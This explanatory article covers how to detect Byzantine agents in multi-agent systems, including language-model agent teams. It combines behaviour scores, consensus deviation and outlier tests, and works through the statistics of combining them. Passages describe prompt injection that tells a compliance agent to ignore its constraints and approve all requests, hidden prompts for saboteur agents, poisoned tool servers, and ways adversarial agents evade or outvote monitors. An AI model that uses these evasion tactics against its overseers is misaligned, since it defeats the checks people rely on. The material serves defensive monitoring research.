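# Identifying Byzantine agents in multi-agent AI systems from behaviour, consensus and statistical signals

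## What a Byzantine agent is and what it means to detect one

A Byzantine agent is a member of a group that may act in any way, because it is broken or because someone hostile controls it. It may send false values, fall silent, give different members different answers, or work correctly for a month and then misbehave. The group might consist of processors in an aircraft, computers that keep a shared ledger, robots, or programs that use large language models to choose their messages and actions. An honest agent follows the behaviour its designers assigned, though it can still make mistakes.

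Detecting Byzantine agents means identifying which members of a group are Byzantine. Flagging an agent marks it as a suspect, and whether to repair it, remove it or give its vote less weight is a separate decision. Much of the classical theory instead studies how a group can reach a sound result while Byzantine members are still in it.

### The Byzantine generals problem

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease of the research institute SRI International. In the problem, several generals surround an enemy city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. Lamport later explained that he presented it as a story because he had seen how much attention a story brought to the dining philosophers, a well-known computing puzzle. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed them to Byzantine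 after a colleague reminded him that some Albanians might read the paper.

Lamport and his co-authors reduce the problem to one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

Suppose one of four generals is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each then obeys the majority of his three reports. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat, Lieutenant 2 still hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 1, so he correctly attacks. If the commander is the traitor instead, he might send "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 3 to try to split them. The lieutenants truthfully pass on what they heard,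 so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack.

With three generals the method fails. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. But Lieutenant 2 has to obey his own order for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

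Lamport and colleagues extend this to groups of any size, showing that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. They argue by contradiction. If a method worked for 3f generals, three generals could use it by each simulating a third of the larger group. One traitor among the three would account for at most f traitors in the larger group, so the method would give the three generals a solution, which is impossible. The paper also gives a procedure that works for any group with at least 3f + 1 members, so the bound is exact. A group needs four members to cope with one traitor, seven for two, and ten for three.

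The bound applies to unsigned messages. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message, but a member can misreport what someone else told him. Unforgeable signatures remove the bound, since a commander who signs two different orders reveals that he is a traitor.

The procedure ensures that processors agree on a value, but not that the value is correct. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and that their method can at most make every processor use that same value. The procedure therefore does not detect an agent that gives everybody the same wrong answer.

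### Tolerating a traitor without finding him

Lieutenant 2, in the group of four, made the right decision but still does not know who the traitor is. His three reports would be the same whether Lieutenant 3 lied or the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 3 can work this out. He heard "retreat" from the commander, and his two colleagues both report "attack". If the commander were loyal, both colleagues would be lying, and the group has at most one traitor. But Lieutenant 3 cannot convince the others, because he would tell the same story if he were the traitor. The group therefore acts soundly without removing the traitor.

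Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, distinguish fault masking, which hides the symptoms of a limited number of faults from users, from fault detection, which identifies the faulty components so that someone can isolate and repair them. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) similarly distinguishes fault tolerance from accountability, which means detecting a failure after it happens and producing undeniable evidence against the component responsible.

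Knowing that a fault has occurred may not reveal which node is faulty. In an example from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, nodes F and H each send a number between 1 and 10 to node D, which adds them and sends the total to node K. K receives 23. The total should be at most 20, so at least one of D, F and H is faulty, but K cannot tell which, or how many. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov measure how precisely the system has located the fault by the size of this set of suspects. Ideally the set contains one node, and at worst it contains every node outside the group investigating the fault.

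A system can identify Byzantine agents only if it is built to do so. According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), the processes in a blockchain are not accountable by default, and their faults often go undetected. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger guarantee. Ordinary protocols guarantee nothing once the share of hostile nodes passes a threshold, typically a third. An accountable protocol responds to a breach by producing a "certificate of guilt", which names a fairly large set of guilty nodes and never an honest one, though it may miss some of the guilty. Statistical and behavioural methods don't guarantee that honest agents will not be accused, so the number of honest agents they accuse matters as much as the number of bad ones they catch.

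One reason to identify traitors even when the group can tolerate them is that it can tolerate only a limited number. A group of seven can tolerate two traitors, and one who stays hidden takes up half of that allowance indefinitely. Identifying the wrong general also does harm. If the group of four expels an honest general, three remain, one of them a traitor, which is the case that has no solution.

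### Faulty agents and adversarial agents

An agent can go wrong by accident or because someone wants it to, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds of agent Byzantine. It defines a faulty agent as one that follows the protocol but gives incorrect or noisy responses because of internal error, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent, in its definition, ignores the protocol and acts arbitrarily, for example by sending inconsistent information to different neighbours.

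Lee and colleagues call every non-adversarial agent honest, so a weak but non-adversarial model counts as both Byzantine and honest. Under the older convention in distributed computing, a node is correct as long as its outputs are ones that its assigned algorithm would produce. By that convention, a weak model that follows its instructions but gets a sum wrong is honest, and flagging it is a false alarm. The same detector can therefore score quite differently under the two conventions.

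Language models also make the convention less clear. A conventional program has one correct output, or a small set of them, for each input and state, so an auditor can check its output. An instruction such as "compare this filing with the regulations" does not specify a single correct output, and there is no agreed point at which poor work becomes a departure from assigned behaviour.

Peers are in a worse position than auditors because they usually see only the message. A wrong total looks the same whether the sender made an arithmetic mistake or planted the error. Lee and colleagues rely on this in their test adversary, which replays a weaker model's answers and attaches a false claim of complete confidence. The reasoning and wording can't reveal the adversary, because an ordinary model wrote the text while trying and failing to answer the question.

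Observing an agent over several rounds may show whether it is faulty or adversarial when a single message cannot. Lee and colleagues describe faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine because further discussion may correct them, whereas an adversary has no reason to accept correction. The two kinds also need different remedies. A second attempt or a better model may fix a faulty agent, but if the agent is adversarial, someone needs to cut off its access and find out how the attacker got in.

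### How a language-model agent goes bad

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to write or do next, often using tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studies a team of six agents that analyses company filings. An orchestrator divides up the work and gathers the results. A retrieval agent fetches documents, a code agent runs calculations, an analysis agent interprets the data, a compliance agent checks the output against regulations, and an output agent comes last.

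Such an agent can go wrong through plain error, as when the model misreads a table or invents a figure. It can also go wrong because of a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any conversation starts). *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) includes an agent of this second type, instructed by a hidden prompt to prevent the group from agreeing while appearing to cooperate.

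Attackers can also compromise an agent without changing its instructions. In prompt injection, they place commands inside material that the agent will read. The model receives commands and data as one stream of text, so it may obey them. Paul and Nandy describe a compliance agent that receives a tool response telling it to ignore its constraints and approve all requests. The agent takes the instruction into its reasoning and sends an approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the agent and passes the approval on without checking it.

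An attacker may also control the tool itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that an agent cannot distinguish from legitimate ones, with instructions hidden in the descriptions that explain how to use the tools. Chu traces nearly all attacks through tools to one design flaw: agents receive tool output with no label showing how far to trust it, although the outside environment is their least trustworthy source.

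It is hard to say which agent is Byzantine in cases like the false approval, where the compliance agent did what an attacker wanted and the orchestrator did its job using bad information. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for teams of language-model agents, counts an agent as compromised if it is an attacker or if an attacker has manipulated it. On a broad reading, that could include the orchestrator too. Anyone evaluating a detector first has to decide which agents count as Byzantine.

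Chu argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance does not carry over to teams of AI agents, because it assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of bad members, while an injected instruction can spread from agent to agent during a run. Chu seems right about the spreading, but the classical theory assumes determinism only of the loyal members. The 1982 bound lets traitors do anything, but Lamport and colleagues say that majority voting depends on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. Honest language-model agents often don't, so disagreement alone is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

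### Three signals and what each one needs

Without proof, a detector must rely on indirect evidence. A behaviour score rates how well or how normally an agent has acted, based on its own record. Consensus deviation is the distance between an agent's output and what the group reports. Outlier detection uses statistical methods to find members unlike the rest of a population. A system can use one of these or combine several, and the rule for combining them also has large effects.

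**Behaviour.** Paul and Nandy's team of agents includes a behaviour monitor. They map which agents may send messages to which, and the monitor flags unexpected recipients, unusual message volumes, atypical content and steps out of order. If the compliance agent normally reports to the orchestrator but starts writing to the code agent, its score changes even if every sentence it writes is sensible.

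The reference here is a description of normal conduct, either a history or, as in this case, a written specification. On its own, the monitor cut the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%, but it cut the success rate of instructions hidden in tool outputs only from 43% to 38%. This is roughly what one would expect, since a poisoned answer can travel along a permitted route at the usual time. The models in the experiment date from 2024, so the difference between the two results is more informative than the rates themselves. Using a history has a further weakness, because if an agent was bad from its first day, its bad conduct is recorded as normal.

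**Consensus.** Suppose five agents read the same filing and report a company's revenue, in billions, as 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.0. The median, or middle value, is 4.2. Four agents are within 0.1 of it and the fifth is 4.8 away, so the fifth is the obvious suspect. This signal needs no history, but it does need a trustworthy majority. If three agents report 9.0 and the other two report 4.1 and 4.2, the median is 9.0, and the detector flags the two that read the filing correctly. Three agents that run on the same model and misread the same footnote would produce this result without colluding.

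**Outliers.** An outlier detector can use features other than agents' answers, such as the length of a message or the contents of an agent's memory. *PropGuard* has a diagnosing model compare memories across the team. If some agents' memories contain extra passages while the others contain only the original query, the extra passages are probably poisoned. This is even more likely if the agent's answer follows those passages instead of common knowledge.

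To identify a Byzantine agent by comparing it with others, the detector needs a population of comparable agents, most of them sound. The comparison makes sense when every agent received the same query and nothing else. It would go wrong in Paul and Nandy's team, where the six agents have six different roles and hardly form such a population. The retrieval agent, for example, holds passages that no other agent has, because its job is to fetch them.

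### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually test a detector by planting Byzantine agents in a team, so they know which agents it should flag. The table shows an invented team of ten, three of them Byzantine. The detector gives each agent a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags every agent that scores 0.4 or more.

| Agent | True type | Suspicion score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Byzantine | 0.92 | yes |
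| 2 | honest | 0.78 | yes |
| 3 | Byzantine | 0.71 | yes |
| 4 | honest | 0.45 | yes |
| 5 | Byzantine | 0.34 | no |
| 6 | honest | 0.30 | no |
| 7 | honest | 0.22 | no |
| 8 | honest | 0.15 | no |
| 9 | honest | 0.11 | no |
| 10 | honest | 0.05 | no |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of Byzantine agents that the detector flags, here two of three, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest agents that it flags, here two of seven, or 29%. Precision is the share of flagged agents that are Byzantine, here two of four, or 50%.

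F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, or twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, that is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or about 0.57. The harmonic mean stays low when either number is low, which makes the score harder to inflate by flagging every agent. A detector that flagged all ten agents would have a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 30%, so its F1 would be about 0.46.

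All four measures depend on the threshold. At 0.33 instead of 0.4, the same detector would catch agent 5 without accusing any more honest agents, and F1 would rise to 0.75. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen Byzantine agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three Byzantine and seven honest agents make 21 pairs. Agent 1 outscores all seven honest agents, agent 3 outscores six and agent 5 outscores five, which gives 18 of 21, or 0.86.

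AUROC does not account for how rare Byzantine agents are, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 can still have low precision. If the same detector, with the same threshold and the same true and false positive rates, monitors 100 agents of which three are Byzantine, it still catches two of the three but also flags about 28 of the 97 honest agents. Its precision drops from 50% to roughly 7%.

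## How combining three signals misses some agents and wrongly accuses others

A detector that accuses 28 honest agents to catch two Byzantine ones is hard to use. Flagging an agent only when several signals agree reduces false alarms but also misses more Byzantine agents. The size of both effects depends on whether the signals tend to be wrong about the same agents.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, five are Byzantine. A monitor computes a behaviour score, a consensus deviation and an outlier score for every agent, and sets a threshold on each. If each signal alone flags 80% of Byzantine agents and 10% of honest ones, a monitor that used only one signal would on average catch four of the five Byzantine agents and accuse 9.5 of the 95 honest ones.

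### Three ways to count flags

The intersection rule flags an agent only if all three signals flag it, the two-of-three rule if at least two do, and the union rule if any does.

We assume for now that the signals are independent, so whether one signal flags a Byzantine agent doesn't change the chance that another will, and the same is true for honest agents. The intersection rule then catches 0.8³ of Byzantine agents, or 51.2%, and wrongly accuses 0.1³ of honest ones, or 0.1%. The union rule misses a Byzantine agent only if all three signals miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, but it wrongly accuses 1 − 0.9³ of honest agents, or 27.1%. The two-of-three rule catches a Byzantine agent if exactly two signals flag it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so its detection rate is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives its false alarm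 rate, 2.8%.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Byzantine agents caught, of 5 | Honest agents accused, of 95 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 10% | 4.0 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Intersection | 51.2% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 0.1 | 96% |
| Two-of-three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 63% |
| Union | 99.2% | 27.1% | 5.0 | 25.7 | 16% |

Engineers have long used these rules, which they call AND, OR and k-out-of-n, to combine sensor reports. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, gives the same formulas for sensors that each report whether something is present, such as a radio transmission. In the hypothetical group, each signal acts as a sensor that reports whether an agent is Byzantine.

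In the table, the two-of-three rule catches more Byzantine agents and accuses fewer honest ones than a single signal does, but its precision also depends on how common Byzantine agents are. With one Byzantine agent in a group of 1,000, the rule would accuse about 28 honest agents and catch the Byzantine one 89.6% of the time, for a precision of about 3%. Even the intersection rule would accuse roughly two honest agents for every Byzantine agent it caught.

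Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how severe this gets in computer security. The example is a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, which is the intersection rule's false alarm rate, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such systems, and expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

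### When the signals make the same mistakes

If we can't assume the three signals are independent, their individual rates determine only a range for the combined rate. The ends of that range are called Fréchet bounds. The intersection rule detects at most 80% of Byzantine agents, because all three signals can't flag an agent more often than any one of them does. Each signal misses 20%, so if they all miss different agents, the rule misses 60% and detects only 40%. The rule's false alarm rate is 10% if the signals always flag the same honest agents, and zero if no honest agent is flagged by all three.

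| Rule | Possible detection rates | Possible false alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 40% to 80% | 0% to 10% |
| Two-of-three | 70% to 100% | 0% to 15% |
| Union | 80% to 100% | 10% to 30% |

The 15% means that requiring two signals can produce more false alarms than using one. This happens when the false flags fall on the same agents in pairs. If three signals each flag 10% of honest agents, their flags can cover 30% of those agents once or 15% twice. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) credits the general result, which holds under any kind of dependence between the signals, to the statistician Rüger.

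The intersection rule can also have its lowest detection rate and its highest false alarm rate at the same time, because the signals may flag the same honest agents but miss different Byzantine ones. In the worst case, the rule catches two of the five Byzantine agents and accuses 9.5 honest ones. A single signal would catch four and accuse the same number of honest agents.

Real signals will usually fall somewhere between the extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the joint error of two judges into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation:

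joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The p's are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If each signal accuses 10% of honest agents, the probability that both accuse the same honest agent is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of language models on the same false claims. With that correlation, two detection signals would jointly accuse 3.25% of honest agents, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

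Consensus deviation and outlier detection are likely to be more strongly correlated, because they often start from the same quantity. If the outlier test's features include the agent's answer, or anything that follows from it, such as the argument for it, an agent that fails one test will tend to fail the other. This harms correct dissenters most, meaning agents that give the right answer when most of the group is wrong. A correct dissenter is both far from the consensus and an outlier, so a two-of-three rule will flag it whatever its behaviour score.

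It isn't rare for a dissenting agent to be right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports debates among three language models from different vendors on 1,754 benchmark questions. The models ended up split two against one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5%). None of the models was malicious, so a monitor that flagged the dissenter each time would have made 686 false accusations, about a quarter of them against the only agent with the right answer.

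He and colleagues also tested whether the way the models argued could reveal when the majority was wrong. They trained a classifier on features such as whether the lone model had kept its position and whether it had brought in new arguments. When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. This is some evidence that behaviour carries information that the vote does not, though a language model supplied eight of the 22 features. The 81.2% may also overstate the method's accuracy, because He and colleagues chose the decision threshold for each benchmark to maximise the net gain. Having a language model read the debates and rule on them directly gave worse results than keeping the majority vote.

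The problem gets worse when agents give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Such mistakes form a tight cluster, so an outlier test treats them as correct and flags a lone right answer as the outlier. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

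Adding more agents to the group does little to fix this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli sums up the loss with a formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

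effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli measured it at 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Three detection signals with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent signals. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time, although people also disagree on some of the 1,000 items, so "wrong" is sometimes a matter of opinion. In those cases, a tenth agent with the right answer would have disagreed with all nine.

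Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts on claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

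### Hiding from one signal

The 80% detection rate applies to Byzantine agents that do nothing to avoid the monitor. If they learn to look honest on one signal, it flags them only 10% of the time, as often as it flags honest agents. The intersection rule then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 6.4%, of them if the signals are independent. That is about one Byzantine agent across three groups of 100 like the hypothetical one.

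| Signals on which the agent looks honest | Intersection | Two-of-three | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| One | 6.4% | 67.2% | 96.4% |
| Two | 0.8% | 15.4% | 83.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

The intersection rule is fragile because an attacker can choose which signal to defeat, and will presumably choose the easiest. Adding a fourth signal to this rule would give the attacker another option. Defeating one signal barely affects the union rule, but that rule still accuses 25.7 honest agents. Two-of-three catches 3.4 of the five and accuses 2.7 honest agents, so it is a reasonable choice if the designers expect attackers to defeat one signal but not two.

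Some signals are easy to defeat. Instructions hidden in tool outputs defeated Paul and Nandy's behaviour monitor. Kallas describes several ways to hide among radios that report whether a frequency is in use. If the frequency is busy half the time, a radio that inverts every reading still reports "busy" half the time, so a test that measures only how often each radio reports "busy" can't distinguish it from an honest one. In what Kallas calls a "hit-and-run" attack, the attacker estimates how suspicious it looks, lies while it is under the threshold, then behaves honestly until the suspicion fades.

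Kallas also describes a scheme that amounts to an intersection rule. It excludes a radio only if its trust value, which is based on its past reports, and a separate consistency value both fall too low. The consistency value is meant to protect honest radios when trust values are unstable, for instance because there are few reports. But an attacker that keeps either value high enough stays in the group. The designers tested the scheme against only one attacker at a time, so their tests don't show how well it works against several.

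### When most of the group colludes

In a hypothetical example, seven agents report the temperature of a warehouse. The three honest agents report 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 degrees. The other four have agreed to lie and report 30.0, 30.1, 30.1 and 30.2. The median is 30.0, so each honest agent has a consensus deviation of about ten degrees, while each colluder's is at most 0.2. An outlier test also flags the three honest agents, because their reports are far from the cluster of four.

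Whether the behaviour score helps depends on how it is calculated. Many reputation systems score agents by how often their past reports matched the group's decision. If the four have colluded from the start, they determined all those decisions, so they have perfect records and the honest agents have very poor ones. All three signals then flag the three honest agents and none of the four colluders. The detection rate is 0% and the false alarm rate is 100%, whether the monitor uses intersection, two-of-three or union.

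If the monitor then expels the agents it has flagged, only the four colluders remain, and they agree completely. With three colluders instead of four, the outcome reverses, because the median of four honest reports and three false ones is an honest report. Signals that depend on the majority therefore work until the colluders have a majority, then abruptly start flagging honest agents.

Kallas reports a similar limit for large sensor networks, where a central computer can do no better than flip a coin once half the sensors are Byzantine. One scheme in Kallas's review counts how often each radio disagrees with the majority decision. With fewer than 40% attackers, it could isolate them with a probability above 95% while almost never isolating an honest radio. Another scheme can work even when more than half the sensors are Byzantine, but it requires a description of honest reports in advance.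 The monitor needs a reference like this that the colluders' votes can't affect, and in the warehouse a trusted thermometer would provide one.

Colluders without a majority can also split an attack into parts so that no single agent's share looks suspicious.

### Outlier tests in small groups

Teams of language-model agents often have fewer than a dozen members, and in groups that small a standard outlier test can fail completely. The usual test, the three-sigma rule, computes each value's z-score (its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation) and flags any value with a z-score above 3 or below −3. Suppose ten agents report 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52 and 90. The mean is 54 and the standard deviation is about 12.7, so 90 has a z-score of 36 / 12.7, or 2.83, and the rule does not flag it.

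A bigger lie doesn't help the test catch the agent. If the tenth agent reported 9,000, its z-score would rise only to 2.85, because the false value pulls the mean towards itself and, more importantly, inflates the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit the statistician Shiffler with showing that no z-score in a group of n can exceed (n − 1)/√n. The formula comes from the case where n − 1 agents all report x and one reports x + ny. The mean is then x + y and the standard deviation is y√n, so the odd one out has a z-score of (n − 1)y divided by y√n, and y, which sets the size of the lie, cancels.

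With ten agents the ceiling is 2.85, and with eleven it is 3.02, so a three-sigma rule can't flag any agent in a group of ten or fewer. In a group of eleven, it flags an agent only if the other ten almost exactly agree.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a modified z-score, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median. The modified score is 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD, where the constant puts it on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score for normally distributed data. They suggest flagging any value whose modified score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. In the example, the median is 50 and the MAD is 1, so the value 90 has a modified score of 0.6745 × 40, or about 27.

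The two tests differ in how much bad data they can tolerate. A single value, if extreme enough, can shift a mean or a standard deviation by any amount. The median of ten values stays within the range of the true ones if at most four are false, and the median of seven does if at most three are. The four colluders in the warehouse exceeded this limit.

Ordinary z-scores do even worse with two liars than with one. In an example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, eight values lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. The two high values have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91 because both inflate the standard deviation, an effect called masking. Their modified z-scores are about 26. A more formal method removes the most extreme value, recalculates, and repeats this up to a chosen number of suspects. It flags nothing at the first step, but after it removes 8.3, 8.2 stands out clearly, so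 it flags both.

The opposite error, swamping, occurs when a real outlier makes a normal value look like an outlier too. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show this with 11 measurements of gear-tooth strength, of which only the lowest, 1958, is an outlier. A test that assumes two low outliers also flags 2185, which is normal. A monitor that assumes too many Byzantine agents could accuse an honest agent in the same way.

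The modified score can fail when agents often give identical answers. If six of ten agents report exactly 50, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. If the MAD is tiny, an agent that rounds differently can get an enormous score. A designer can avoid this by setting a minimum for the MAD, but then has to decide how much honest variation to expect. The score also produces false alarms on ordinary data. When Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated samples of ten normally distributed values, a cut-off of 3.41 gave false labels at a 10% rate. They present the method as a way to pick out values for further investigation.

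Neither test detects false values that look ordinary. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented sample of 20 measurements, four of which came from a badly set instrument. One of the four is 17.64, which is obviously wrong, but the other three are between 7 and 8, like the good measurements. If each measurement had come from a different agent, the best outlier test available would have caught only one of the four Byzantine agents.

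### Testing the same agents repeatedly

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checks agents every round will wrongly flag many of them over time. If rounds are independent, an honest agent has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 rounds without a flag, and so a 63% chance of being falsely accused at least once. In the hypothetical group, the intersection rule would by then have flagged about 60 of the 95 honest agents. If a single flag leads to expulsion, the group would have lost most of its honest members.

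Real rounds overlap in the data they use, which changes the figure. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial in which the treatment had no effect, checking the accumulating data 100 times with a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time. At least one check gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated trials. If the 100 tests had been independent, at least one would have done so in over 99% of trials, but each check reused data from earlier ones. Similarly, an agent's behaviour score today may draw on much the same record as yesterday's, so false accusations may fall repeatedly on the same few honest agents instead of spreading across the group.

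The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of rounds. To keep an honest agent's overall risk to 5% across 1,000 rounds, the designers can allow a false alarm rate of 0.005% per round. They must then know the number of rounds in advance, and a threshold that strict will miss many Byzantine agents.

It is usually better to let evidence build up, since Byzantine agents also face repeated tests. If the monitor acts only when the intersection rule flags an agent at least twice in ten independent rounds, it would catch 99.1% of Byzantine agents and accuse only 0.0045% of honest ones. Both figures are much better than those for a single round, but they assume that each round is a fresh chance to catch the agent. If an agent has found a lasting way around one signal, so that the intersection rule flags it in only 6.4% of rounds, the monitor would catch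 it only about 13% of the time.

### Weighing signals instead of counting them

Counting rules need little advance knowledge. The designers choose a threshold for each signal and decide how many flags are enough to accuse an agent. But the rules don't account for how far an agent exceeded a threshold or how reliable each signal is.

A weighted sum uses more of the information. The monitor multiplies each of the three scores by a weight, adds the results, and flags agents whose total is too high. This requires putting the scores on a common scale and choosing the weights and the cut-off, either by judgement or from past cases where the Byzantine agents are known. In its experiments with a simulated traffic network, *BARD-MARL* (2026) instead ranks agents by suspicion and flags a number set by the assumed share of Byzantine agents. With an assumed share of 5%, this method flags five agents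 in a group of 100 even when all of them are honest.

A likelihood ratio gives the weights a firmer basis. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the agent is Byzantine, divided by its probability if the agent is honest. In the hypothetical group, a flag from any signal has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If the signals are independent, the monitor can multiply their ratios, then multiply the result by the prior odds that an agent is Byzantine, which are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

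| Flags | Combined ratio | Chance that the agent is Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 96% |
| 2 | 14.2 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.06% |

An agent with exactly two flags is more likely to be honest than Byzantine. The two-of-three rule has a precision of 63% only because it pools these doubtful cases with the much stronger three-flag cases. If missing a Byzantine agent is as harmful as falsely accusing an honest one, the monitor should flag only agents that are more likely than not to be Byzantine, which means using the intersection rule. Two-of-three becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false accusation. The union rule is worthwhile only if a miss is about 48 times as harmful.

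Because the three signals are equally good, the likelihood ratio here depends only on the number of flags. With unequal signals, counting flags can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose signal A flags 80% of Byzantine agents and 1% of honest ones, while B and C each flag 60% of Byzantine agents and 30% of honest ones. An agent flagged only by A has a combined likelihood ratio of about 26. An agent flagged by B and C but not A has a ratio of about 0.8, which slightly favours innocence. A two-of-three rule would flag the second agent and clear the first. Kallas describes the Chair-Varshney rule, a corresponding method for sensors, which adds the logarithms of the individual signals' ratios and minimises the average loss from mistakes when its assumptions hold.

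To meet those assumptions, the designers must know each signal's detection and false alarm rates, how common Byzantine agents are, and what each kind of mistake costs. The signals must also be independent. If all three were copies of one another, three flags would have a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 512, and the chance that the agent was Byzantine would be 30% instead of 96%. To allow for dependence, the designers could estimate how often each of the eight possible patterns of flags occurs among Byzantine agents and among honest ones, but they would need many examples of both. An attacker can also change the detection rates by behaving differently.

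With the Neyman-Pearson approach, designers don't need to know how harmful each kind of error is or how common Byzantine agents are. They set the highest false alarm rate they will accept, then choose the rule that detects the most Byzantine agents within that limit. If the limit in the hypothetical group is 3%, two-of-three is the best of the three counting rules. Designers still need to know how the signals behave for both honest and Byzantine agents.

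Sequential tests apply likelihood ratios to evidence that arrives over time. In Abraham Wald's version, the monitor multiplies together the ratios from successive rounds. It labels the agent Byzantine if the product crosses an upper threshold, labels it honest if the product crosses a lower one, and otherwise waits for another round. For a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the thresholds are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, they are 950 and about 0.05. An agent that trips all three signals in the first round scores 512, so the monitor waits for more evidence, while an agent that trips none scores 0.011 and is cleared immediately.

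Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test, but Kallas notes that poor evidence can keep it between the thresholds for a long time. Clearing an agent early is also risky if the agent may be waiting to misbehave. If the monitor restarts the test after each clearance, the 0.1% limit applies to each restart separately, so false alarms accumulate again.

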